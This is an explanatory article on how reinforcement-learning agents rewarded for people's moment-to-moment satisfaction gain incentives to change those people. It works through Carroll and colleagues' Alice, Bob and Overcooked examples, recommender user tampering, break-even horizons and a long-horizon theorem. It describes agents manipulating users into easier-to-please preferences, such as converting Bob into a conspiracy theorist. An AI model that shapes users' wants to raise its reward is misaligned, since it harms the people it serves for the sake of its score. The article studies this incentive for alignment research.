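# Real-time preference satisfaction and the incentive to make humans easier to please

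## Rewarding an AI for giving people what they want now

Real-time preference satisfaction scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system at each moment by how well its behaviour suits what a person wants at that moment. Developers use this score as a reward and train the system to get as much of it as it can. But people's wants change, and the system's own behaviour can change them, so the system may get more reward by making a person easier to please than by serving the person well.

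Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Suppose the developer scores the assistant each day on how satisfied Alice is that day. Constant encouragement is tiresome, and every lapse feels bad as long as she worries about her health. During training, the assistant learns that soothing her worry satisfies her more than continuing to encourage her. So it soothes her and goes along with her requests for fast food, and in time Alice eats badly without guilt. She is genuinely content, but this outcome might well have horrified her when she first asked for help.

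### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

The assistant in this story is trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the assistant. Its *environment* is everything it acts on, including Alice. The *state* is the situation at a given step (what Alice has eaten this week, what she has just typed), an *action* is something the agent can do, such as suggesting a salad, and the *reward* is the score it receives. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Training may start from a policy that is little better than random. As the agent tries different actions, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high total reward become more common. Training will reinforce a strategy such as "calm Alice about her health" if it earns high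 rewards and the agent happens on it often enough, even if nobody wrote that strategy down.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted in the present one, and a reward function R. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Write π for the policy, sₜ and aₜ for the state and the action at step t, and E for the average over whatever chance may do. The task is then to

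choose π to maximise E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

H is the *horizon*, the number of future steps over which training adds up the reward when it selects a policy. A longer horizon can change which one it selects. Suppose Alice rates each day out of ten. Encouragement earns a 6 every day. Soothing earns a 3 on each of the first two days, while she still wants the assistant to hold her to her resolution, and a 9 every day after that. Over three days, encouragement totals 18 and soothing 15. Over four days, both total 24. Over thirty days, soothing totals 258 and encouragement 180.

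Many systems also *discount* later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0 the agent is *myopic* and pursues only the immediate reward. If Alice's ratings went on indefinitely, soothing would earn more total discounted reward than encouragement at any γ above about 0.71.

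Some learning systems lack this structure. In online advertising, as Murphy describes it, the agent sees which web page a user is looking at, picks an advertisement, and collects a reward if the user clicks. The model for this is a *contextual bandit*, which assumes that the agent's choice does not affect what it will face next, so the agent gains nothing in the model by changing the user. A Markov decision process drops this assumption, so the agent's actions can alter its environment, including Alice's attitude to fast food.

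### What the score measures

Saying that the assistant gives Alice what she wants conflates several things. What a person wants, what they say or click, what satisfies them and what is good for them can all differ.

Developers can observe only what users say and click. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees, are mostly rewarded for *engagement*. This means observable responses such as clicks, likes and viewing time, which stand in for satisfaction. Platforms once relied more on user ratings, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that the industry has widely abandoned rating-based systems because they predicted behaviour less well. That is a sensible reason for commercial recommenders, since behaviour is their target.

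But people's behaviour doesn't reliably show what they want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photographs. The recommender has identical records of the two, but an article on federal politics would probably interest only the first. Mistakes cause a similar problem. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that if a machine assumes people always act rationally and sees someone lose at chess, it might conclude that the player preferred to lose.

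There is also measured evidence of a gap. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of the social network X and scored their answers on a standard scale of 19 basic values. They then compared posts from accounts each user followed with the "For You" feed that X's algorithm assembles. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that agreed with them, and the suggested explanation is that people engage more with what they disagree with. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds, found that participants said they preferred high-quality sources but showed no such preference in their engagement. Feeds built from their stated preferences differed more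 from the engagement-maximising feed than a random feed did. These findings don't prove that survey answers reflect what people truly want better than clicks do, since people may overstate their appetite for serious news. They do show that a designer's choice between the two affects what people see.

A person can also get what they want without being satisfied by it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If he becomes one, he finds that he dislikes the life. Alice, by contrast, ends up satisfied without getting what she asked for. She may or may not also be well off, although on some theories of welfare, having satisfied desires is all or nearly all there is to a good life.

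Better measurement would help the users of X. It would do nothing for Alice, because the score already reports her satisfaction correctly.

### Three ways to raise it

An agent rewarded for satisfaction can serve the person better, for instance by finding Alice a healthy dish she enjoys. It can also attract people who are easier to please, or change the person. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws these distinctions for a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its audience. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material, for example, may draw in readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The recommender can also change what a given reader finds interesting. Exposure to a fake news story makes the story seem more accurate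 afterwards, an effect psychologists call illusory truth, and presumably makes similar stories more appealing. For news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues regard anything other than better prediction as a kind of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it. They attribute the problem to designers specifying the goal without specifying how the algorithm may reach it.

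How much an agent can gain by changing its audience depends on whether it is scored on average or total satisfaction. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service in which different types of user arrive and leave until arrivals balance departures for each type. The resulting population can differ from the one that first signed up. Suppose a service has a hundred users, half with a satisfaction of 8 and half with a satisfaction of 4, for an average of 6. If the less satisfied half leaves, the average rises to 8, though nobody is any happier. The total falls from 600 to 400, so an agent rewarded for the total needs satisfied newcomers to replace the people it has lost. Alice's assistant has only one user, so it can raise its score only by serving her better or by changing her.

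The agent gains from changing Alice when it can move her to an *easy preference*, meaning one from which it gets a high satisfaction score for little effort. Alice's later taste for guilt-free fast food is easy because one order satisfies it. Her earlier wish to become healthy took weeks of effort and might have failed anyway. How easy a preference is depends on the agent. An appetite for angry political videos is easy for a platform that already has a million of them and hard for a cookery assistant. Easy preferences, such as preferring tap water to champagne, are not bad in themselves.

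The line between serving people and changing them is also less sharp than the list suggests. A recommender that plays someone their first jazz record may serve them very well and also give them a new taste. Carroll and colleagues use *cognitive state*, written θ, for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome now, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Correcting a false belief therefore changes θ, just as flattery might. The objection is to an agent that causes such a change because the changed person yields more reward, since it would be absurd to object to every change.

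### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described this worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argues that the best policy for this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to show people things they like to click on. A system that can predict what a user will click can supply exactly that, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. The user's mind is part of the environment, and a reinforcement learner modifies its environment wherever doing so raises its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans later used the term *user tampering*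 for cases where a recommender changes users' opinions or preferences to increase later engagement.

A user's predictability helps the system only if the user reliably clicks on something the platform has plenty of, which means having preferences that are easy to satisfy. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the system no reward.

Russell went on to blame these algorithms for consequences as large as the resurgence of fascism. The forum post objects to this claim. Its author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, and the author expected any gain from it to be lost in noise and outweighed by the much larger gain from showing people what they would already click on. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling them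 about something new, such as a video channel whose later episodes they will then watch. This is a reasonable challenge to Russell's history, but it does not show that the incentive is absent, and the incentive does not depend on clicks. In *If We Succeed* Russell writes that machines in general might subtly influence the environment and so gradually mould a person's preferences in directions that make them "easier to satisfy". He adds that culture and propaganda have long done something similar on behalf of those in power. Learning what people want does not by itself stop a machine from altering it, and Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists removing this incentive as an open problem for the kind of AI he proposes, which starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns them from behaviour.

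### Why score by present wants at all

A designer might instead fix the standard at the start and always score the assistant by what Alice wanted on the first day. That looks attractive in her case but much worse in others. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences once and then train it to satisfy those preferences over the long run. The user, Charlie, begins by endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The standard entrenches whatever the person valued when the developers measured it and ignores any later, legitimate change of mind. Even Alice may have a good reason to change her mind. If her doctor has given her the all-clear and she would like a burger, an assistant that follows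 only her first instructions would still refuse her.

Russell also points out that newborn infants lack the rich preferences of adults, and people could not acquire them if preferences never changed. He asks whether a machine should help the person who exists in 2022 or the one who will exist in 2035. Scoring by present wants settles this simply, because the machine helps whichever version exists at the time, and that version judges the moment they are living through. A forty-year-old does not have to live by the wishes they had at twenty, and the designer does not have to decide which set of wishes was right.

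The same openness creates the problem. If Alice thinks things over and stops caring about her diet, the score rightly reflects her new view. It also does so if the assistant talked her out of caring, because it records only her evaluation on the day, not how she came to hold it.

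## The real-time reward objective, with a worked example

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, so it cannot represent someone whose evaluations change. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states the outside world can be in;
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in;
- A, the set of actions the agent can take;
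- T, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state sₜ₊₁ and next cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given the present state sₜ, the present cognitive state θₜ and the action aₜ;
- a reward function R_θ for every cognitive state θ in Θ.

The transition rule updates the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world, so one action can change both what Alice has eaten and what she thinks of it. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give if the agent took action a in state s and state s′ followed. The person can score a situation without being in it. For example, on the first day Alice can rate a fast food order that would be placed on day thirty, and a DR-MDP includes both that rating and the one she gives on day thirty, which may differ.

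Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ, the source of the ratings, as whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if a developer applied it to the person in state θ. Such methods also pick up temporary desires, so a change in θ can be as slight as no longer wanting breakfast after eating it. A single "true" reward function may underlie the rewards learned in different states, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers will ever have access to it.

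### Scoring each step by the person at that step

With one reward function, "maximise the total reward" is a complete instruction. With several, the designer also has to say which of them scores each step. The real-time reward objective uses the one that goes with the person's cognitive state at the time. The agent's task is to

choose π to maximise E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

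Here θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t, and R_θₜ is the corresponding reward function, which scores the agent's action aₜ in state sₜ together with the resulting state sₜ₊₁. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

Only the subscript θₜ is new. It is the person's cognitive state before the action aₜ takes effect. Because θₜ depends on the agent's earlier actions, the agent can affect which reward function will score it later. But an action can't affect the reward function that scores it, so an action that changes the person is scored by the reward function they had before the change.

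### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objective with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed them, and in his natural cognitive state if it did nothing, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. Nothing else changes, so the outside world has only one state. Bob's scores are as follows.

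| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

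Bob starts in his natural state. If the system never acts, he stays there and gives 10 at every step, for a total of 10H. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, natural Bob gives the first step −100. From the second step on he is influenced and gives 100 each time, so the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

| Horizon H | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
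| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 30 | 2,800 | 300 |

Influencing Bob earns more reward when 100H − 200 exceeds 10H, or when H exceeds 200/90, about 2.2. H is a whole number, so influence is better from H = 3, where it earns 100 points instead of 30. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but this is a mistake, since the main text also puts the turning point at the third step.) Mixed policies do no better, because the system loses 90 points for each step it waits before starting and at least 200 if it stops once Bob is influenced. With three or more steps left, the best policy is therefore to make Bob a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him one.

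Natural Bob would value thirty steps of conspiracy theories at −3,000, and influenced Bob would value them at 3,000. The real-time total is 2,800 because natural Bob scores only the first step, at full weight, and influenced Bob scores the other twenty-nine. Adding their scores assumes that a point means the same to both.

Carroll and colleagues invented these numbers, choosing values that Bob might plausibly report if asked in each cognitive state. Other values would change how many steps influence needs to pull ahead. It would need thirteen if influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories 20 instead of 100, and it would never pull ahead if he gave everything −100. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a broader class of cases, that influence pulls ahead at long enough horizons if the changed person yields more reward per step on average.

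They then attach the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she gives a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she gives a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Real-time reward favours nudging Diana from the same third step. Many people would approve of this, though one could also say that the trainer should respect her wish for peace. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule based only on the states, transitions and scores must give the same verdict on both. Anyone who objects to what happens to Bob but not to Diana must be relying on something the model leaves out, such as whether conspiracy theories are true or exercise is healthy.

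### The same example with discounting

Suppose instead that the interaction has no fixed end and that the agent discounts later rewards by γ. Doing nothing yields 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + …, which sums to 10/(1 − γ). Influence yields −100 at first and then 100γ + 100γ² + …, which sums to 100γ/(1 − γ). So influence wins when

−100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 10/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives −100 + 200γ > 10, so γ must exceed 0.55, which agrees with the earlier threshold. If the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which at γ = 0.55 is again about 2.2 steps.

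Most reinforcement learning uses a γ well above this. Knox and Stone (2014) observe in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that designers who program a reward function in advance rarely set γ below 0.9. At γ = 0.9, influencing Bob yields 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone.

### Recommenders that learn from engagement

A training set-up resembles the real-time objective if the reward at each step comes from the person as they are at that step and the agent maximises the sum, even if nobody writes θ into it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders come close to this when developers train them by reinforcement learning on engagement. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, survey such systems and list as an advantage over older methods that they can take long-term engagement into account. Developers train these recommenders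 either on logs of past use or against simulated users fitted to such logs. In both cases the reward derives from clicks that people made in whatever cognitive state they were in at the time.

*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (2018) gives a typical formulation. The state is the ordered list of a user's past clicks, the action is a choice of k items to display, and the agent maximises cumulative reward. The paper assumes that the reward equals the user's utility and infers that an algorithm maximising it over the long term "is designed to satisfy the user in a long run". That inference is sound if the user's utility function stays the same. But if the first fifty pages of recommendations change what the user likes, the algorithm is maximising the satisfaction of a series of different preferences, some of which it helped to produce.

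Horizons used in practice are longer than three steps but not very long in calendar time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender counts reward over 4 to 10 hours and retrains continuously. Its reported gains in watch time are below one per cent, but they come from tests of individual components, not of a replacement for the whole recommender. Bob changes his outlook in one step. If a real viewer took months to do so, such a system would gain little reward from the change within the hours it counts.

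Most recommenders in use pick items by predicted engagement and do not plan ahead, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. But the engagement they predict may be long-term. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicted watch time for the whole session, which depends on what the system will recommend later in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain its predictions on the resulting data, each round improves on the last policy. They also show that with accurate predictions and a stable environment, the process converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would have found. Real platforms meet neither condition fully, and they also filter and reorder their recommendations for variety.

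Where the argument does apply, the longest time horizon in the system's metrics is the one that matters, and these horizons have been lengthening. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Pyla, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention. Its method, now used in Pinterest's home feed, search and notifications, finds behaviour within a session that predicts whether users will keep coming back, and derives rewards from that behaviour.

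### Trainers who give live feedback

Carroll and colleagues also list TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches an agent and rewards it as it acts. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied it to a wheeled robot named Nexi. Knox taught Nexi five behaviours, such as approaching an object and stopping about two feet away, using a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. The software attributed each press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. It used these data to build a model that predicted the trainer's reward for each action in each situation.

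Each press expresses the trainer's evaluation at that moment, which fits the real-time objective. But Nexi took the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, as if γ were 0. Knox and colleagues reason that a trainer already considers a behaviour's long-term effects when judging it, so the agent need not add up future rewards. Plain TAMER therefore ignores the future rewards that make changing Bob worthwhile. It would leave natural Bob as he is, because 10 is more than −100, but it would keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believed them.

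A later variant, Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER, plans ahead to maximise the sum of predicted human rewards, and it was the first algorithm to do so successfully with a live trainer. Knox and Stone also list other live-feedback systems with γ between 0.7 and 0.99, all above Bob's threshold of 0.55. The comparison is loose because a step can be very short. In the system with γ at 0.99, a step lasts five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counts for only about 0.13 times as much as an immediate one. Training sessions can also be short, which leaves little time to change what a trainer wants. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each taught an agent a bowling game in fifteen minutes, and every agent at least matched its trainer's own score.

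However, Knox and Stone recommend giving recent feedback more weight because a trainer's standards probably shift during a session. The trainer usually judges the agent's performance from outside, so an agent that exploited such shifts would gain by changing the trainer, not whoever else its behaviour affects. A chatbot whose user rated every reply would be closer to Bob's case, since the user would be both the judge and the person affected.

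### What the match assumes

Carroll and colleagues make several idealising assumptions to equate these set-ups with real-time reward. The system's record of a person must be rich enough to reveal their cognitive state. A long history of likes and comments may come close to revealing it for a recommender, but Nexi's only inputs were the distance and angle to an object, which contained no information about Knox. People in the same situation and cognitive state must also change in the same way, so that what the system learns from one user applies to another. Finally, training must cover enough combinations of situations and cognitive states for the policy and the learned rewards to generalise to new users.

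If these assumptions fail, the learned reward blends the judgments of different people in different moods. Training then resembles maximising the reward of one fixed judge, who may not match any real person. Carroll and colleagues expect that this would still reward some undesirable influence, since nobody designed the blend to weigh conflicting preferences sensibly. That is plausible, but weaker than the conclusion about Bob, because a fixed judge's reward creates no direct incentive to make a person easier to please. They present the whole correspondence as informal, and it shows that the objectives resemble each other, not that any deployed system has found a policy like the one that converts Bob.

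### Why adding θ to the state does not help

The real-time objective can also be written with a single reward function, instead of one for each self, by treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world. The state is then the pair (s, θ), and the reward is −100 for showing conspiracy theories to natural Bob and +100 for showing them to influenced Bob. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve, and the solution is still to influence Bob.

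The new notation also makes a choice harder to see. Natural Bob assigned −100 to seeing conspiracy theories after coming to believe them, and influenced Bob assigned +100. The single reward function can include only one of these values, and it uses influenced Bob's. One could defend this by arguing that only the person living through a moment should judge it, but that is an ethical view and does not follow from putting θ in the state.

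The same notation also allows other choices of whose scores to use. If natural Bob's scores apply throughout, doing nothing scores highest at every horizon. If Bob as he is just after each action scores that step, the first conspiracy theory earns +100 and influence scores highest even at H = 1. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process if the state stores the entire history and the agent receives the score at the end. A designer who adds θ to the state must therefore decide which Bob's scores to use.

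## When changing the person pays better than serving them

An agent rewarded for present satisfaction gains by changing a person only under certain conditions. Bob's system, for example, gains by doing so over three steps but not over two. To state these conditions properly, we need to define influence.

### What counts as influence

Bob's views might change over a year without any AI, so the agent's effect has to be measured against a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the *inaction policy*, which does nothing at every step. Under this policy, the person's cognitive state follows its *natural evolution*, a path from θ₀ to θ₁ and so on, or a probability distribution over paths if chance plays a part. A policy *influences* the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. If one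 optimal policy leaves the natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive, because the agent can get the maximum reward without influencing the person.

(Their formula stops at the person's cognitive state before the last action, so taken literally it misses any change which that action causes. Their examples do count such changes, so the path should run one step further.)

This definition is broad. If Alice would otherwise have lost interest in her diet, an assistant that keeps her motivated influences her by preventing that change. Side effects also count. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour changes people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though none of the reward comes from the change. Under narrower definitions in earlier work, this would count as an accident. Carroll and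 colleagues include it because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably harmless. An agent can therefore have an influence incentive without gaining from making a person easier to please.

It also isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means. An assistant can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. Researchers have compared platforms' feeds with reverse chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. The same feed can differ greatly from one of these and little from another.

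### The break-even horizon

Suppose the agent can serve a person as they are and earn r per step. Alternatively, it can spend k steps changing them, earning c per step in the meantime, and then earn r′ per step. Over a horizon of H steps, with H at least k, serving earns Hr and changing earns kc + (H − k)r′. Changing the person pays better when

(H − k)(r′ − r) > k(r − c).

The left side is the extra reward after the change, and the right side is the reward the agent gives up while bringing it about. If r′ is greater than r, this is the same as

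H > k(r′ − c)/(r′ − r).

For Bob, k = 1, c = −100, r = 10 and r′ = 100, which gives the earlier threshold of about 2.2. For Alice, k = 2, c = 3, r = 6 and r′ = 9, which gives a threshold of 4, the point where encouragement and soothing tied.

The threshold grows in proportion to k, so a slower change is worthwhile only over a longer horizon. Suppose serving someone yields a reward of 100 a day, changing them yields 95 a day, and serving the changed person yields 101 a day. Changing them yields more in total only if the horizon is more than six times as long as the change takes. If the change takes three months, the agent must count reward over more than a year and a half.

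Here r must be the reward the agent gets from the best service it can provide, which may be much more than it gets by doing nothing. The two rewards are the same for Bob's system because it has only two actions. Suppose it could also show him good journalism, which he rates at 95 and which leaves his views alone. It would then take more than 40 steps, instead of three, for converting him to yield more total reward than serving him. If he rated the journalism at 100 or more, converting him would never yield more. A system may therefore have an influence incentive simply because the best service it can provide is poor.

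With discounting and no fixed end, the corresponding condition is

γᵏ > (r − c)/(r′ − c), provided that c < r < r′.

This gives the earlier thresholds of 0.55 for Bob and about 0.71 for Alice. But if Alice took 180 days to come round instead of two, γ would have to exceed 0.996, so even an agent with a γ of 0.99, which is high by ordinary standards, would do better to keep encouraging her.

### Where the extra reward comes from

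So far r′ has simply been larger than r. One reason it might be is that the new want is easier to supply. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together. Here a robot cooks with a person who can either put onions into pots or fetch plates and deliver the finished soups. The person cares about the team's score but also likes some jobs more than others. Their cognitive state θ is a number from 0 to 1, and their reward is

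points scored + θ × (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plates delivered).

Each soup takes three onions and one plate. It scores 25 points, plus one point for each of those items that the person likes. The same soup therefore scores 26 points with someone who likes only plates (θ = 0) and 28 with someone who likes only onions (θ = 1).

Carroll and colleagues assume that doing a job makes the person like it more. Each onion the person delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0, so a person who starts at 0 reaches ⅞ after three onions. The robot can start this by blocking the plates. Since the person also wants points, they eventually give up on the plates and pick up an onion. After a few soups they like the work, and the robot earns nearly two extra points per soup.

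Carroll and colleagues do not specify how long the blocking lasts. If the team loses one whole soup, the robot gives up 26 points to gain about 2 on each later soup. By the break-even inequality, the robot would then do better to let the person carry plates unless the game lasts longer than it takes to make 14 soups.

Some evidence suggests that people come to like what they do. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people often valued an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less. This happened mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, so the robot might succeed with someone who had hardly thought about onions and fail with someone who really disliked them. The research also concerns choices, so it may not apply to someone who had little choice because their way to the plates was blocked.

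The changed person may instead have lower standards. Suppose a diner scores each meal by its quality minus the quality they expected. Lowering their expectations by one point raises every later score by one point, as much as cooking each meal one point better would. It may also take far less work, since a cook has to produce the better meal every night but may only need to lower expectations once. Alice's case is partly like this, because she stops judging her days by whether they made her healthier.

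Finally, the changed person may score everything higher. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in their original state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In their changed state, the scores are 25 and 20. They prefer to be left alone in both states. But influence keeps them in the changed state, where even being influenced scores 20, compared with 5 for being left alone in the original state, so the agent influences them at every step except the last. Over ten steps it earns 185, compared with 50 for leaving them alone. The changed person's preference is no easier to satisfy, and the agent's advantage depends on whether scores from the two states share a scale.

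An agent that maximises the total cannot tell these cases apart, because all that enters its calculation is the size of r′ − r.

### What happens at long horizons

The break-even inequality assumes constant rewards and a change the agent can start at once. Carroll and colleagues prove a result without these assumptions. They use the *long-run average reward*, which is the total real-time reward divided by the number of steps, in the limit as that number grows. Their Theorem 1 applies to a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions in which:

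- the person has only two possible cognitive states, original and changed;
- every action has one certain outcome;
- the person changes only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach;
- the change is permanent.

If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than any policy can earn without ever changing them, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. The person's natural evolution here is no change at all, so any policy that changes them influences them.

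1. Take the policy that earns the higher average after the change. If it ever chooses at random, replace the random choice with the best of the actions it was choosing between. This cannot lower its average.
2. Build a new policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, uses the influence action at step k and then follows the policy from step 1.
3. Show that the new policy has the same long-run average as the old one had after the change. In a finite system without chance, an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation must eventually repeat itself. From then on it goes round a loop, and its long-run average is the average for that loop. The first k steps add a fixed amount to the total, and this amount, divided by an ever larger number of steps, shrinks to nothing.
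4. The new policy's average therefore exceeds that of any policy that never changes the person, by more than some positive margin ε. So for each such rival there is a horizon beyond which the new policy's total over h steps is ahead by more than εh.
5. There are finitely many rivals. Beyond the longest of these horizons the new policy beats them all, so no rival can be optimal and every optimal policy changes the person.

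The third step is the most important. The agent loses only a finite amount of reward while changing the person, but its later advantage grows with every time step, so over a long enough horizon it will outweigh any initial loss. Carroll and colleagues don't address one complication in the last step. An agent with a fixed horizon can behave differently as the end approaches, and the number of policies that depend on the time left grows with the horizon. The theorem still holds because a long path through finitely many states consists mostly of loops, and without influence no loop can average more reward than the best long-run average. Adapting to the time left can therefore add only a limited amount of reward.

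### How far the result extends

The theorem does not cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories. Influencing him is still optimal, so the change does not have to be permanent. If a change wears off, the agent has to keep renewing it, and influence is worthwhile only if the average is still higher including the steps spent renewing it.

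Randomness complicates the argument, but part of it still holds. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) includes a proof that a fixed policy's average over T steps differs from its long-run average by at most a constant divided by T, even when transitions are random. A policy with a higher long-run average from the starting point than a given rival will therefore still overtake it. But if an attempt to change someone works half the time and otherwise leaves them permanently hostile, the average over both outcomes may be worse than not trying, even if success would be much better.

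The theorem also adds up rewards without discounting them. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) helps extend it to discounted rewards. In any finite Markov decision process, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any discount factor γ above it, every optimal policy also achieves the highest possible long-run average reward. This applies to the real-time objective once θ is part of the state, so where Theorem 1's condition holds, an agent with γ close enough to 1 will change the person. The threshold depends on the case, and when the change is slow, it can be higher than any γ that developers actually use.

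With more than two cognitive states, the person may also change without the agent's influence. One would then have to compare the reward from influencing the person with the highest reward the agent can get without altering this natural change. The theorem does not include that comparison.

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient condition for influence to be optimal, but influence can also be optimal when that condition fails. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence earns 1 at every step, while avoiding it earns slightly more than 0 at the first step and then 2 and 0 alternately. Influence earns more over three steps (3 against just over 2) but less over four (4 against just over 4). The long-run averages are equal, and the better choice keeps alternating as the horizon grows. They don't expect this to happen in practice, but it rules out any rule that longer horizons always favour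 influence or always discourage it.

### When influence fails to pay or stops paying

Sometimes nothing the agent does affects the person's cognitive state. A change may also take longer than the horizon. For example, an assistant trained on two-day conversations cannot learn during them to bring about a change that takes three days. A longer horizon can make such a change possible but still not worthwhile, since the agent may lose more reward by making the change than it gains, or the changed person may yield no more reward than before.

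The benefit of influence can also fade. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving a person alone gives the agent a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The agent must choose at the start and cannot switch later. Leaving the person alone gives the higher total for runs of up to five steps, influence does for runs of six to fifteen, and leaving them alone does again from sixteen onwards. Testing the agent only at ten steps, or only at twenty, would not reveal that the better choice depends on the length of the run.

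Clickbait reverses the usual order of costs and gains. A user who trusts a recommender gives it more reward for a misleading headline than for ordinary news, but afterwards becomes disillusioned and gives less reward for everything. To put numbers on this, suppose the trusting user gives 5 for news and 8 for clickbait, and a disillusioned one never gives more than 1 again. In the break-even inequality, c is now greater than r, and r′ is less than r:

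(H − 1)(1 − 5) > 1 × (5 − 8).

This holds only when H is 1. The recommender gains immediately and loses later, so influencing the user is optimal only if the horizon ends before the loss. The disillusionment is also a side effect of getting the click. It doesn't make the user easier to please, and the recommender would do better if it could get the click without causing it.

Even at longer horizons, an agent that knows when the interaction will end has reason to use clickbait at the last step. Over two steps, news followed by clickbait earns 13, compared with 10 for news twice and 9 for clickbait first. But many systems have no fixed end. If the recommender plans two steps ahead, takes only the first step and then plans again, it always chooses news, because it never reaches the step where it would use clickbait. Carroll and colleagues find the same difference in their own version of the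 example.

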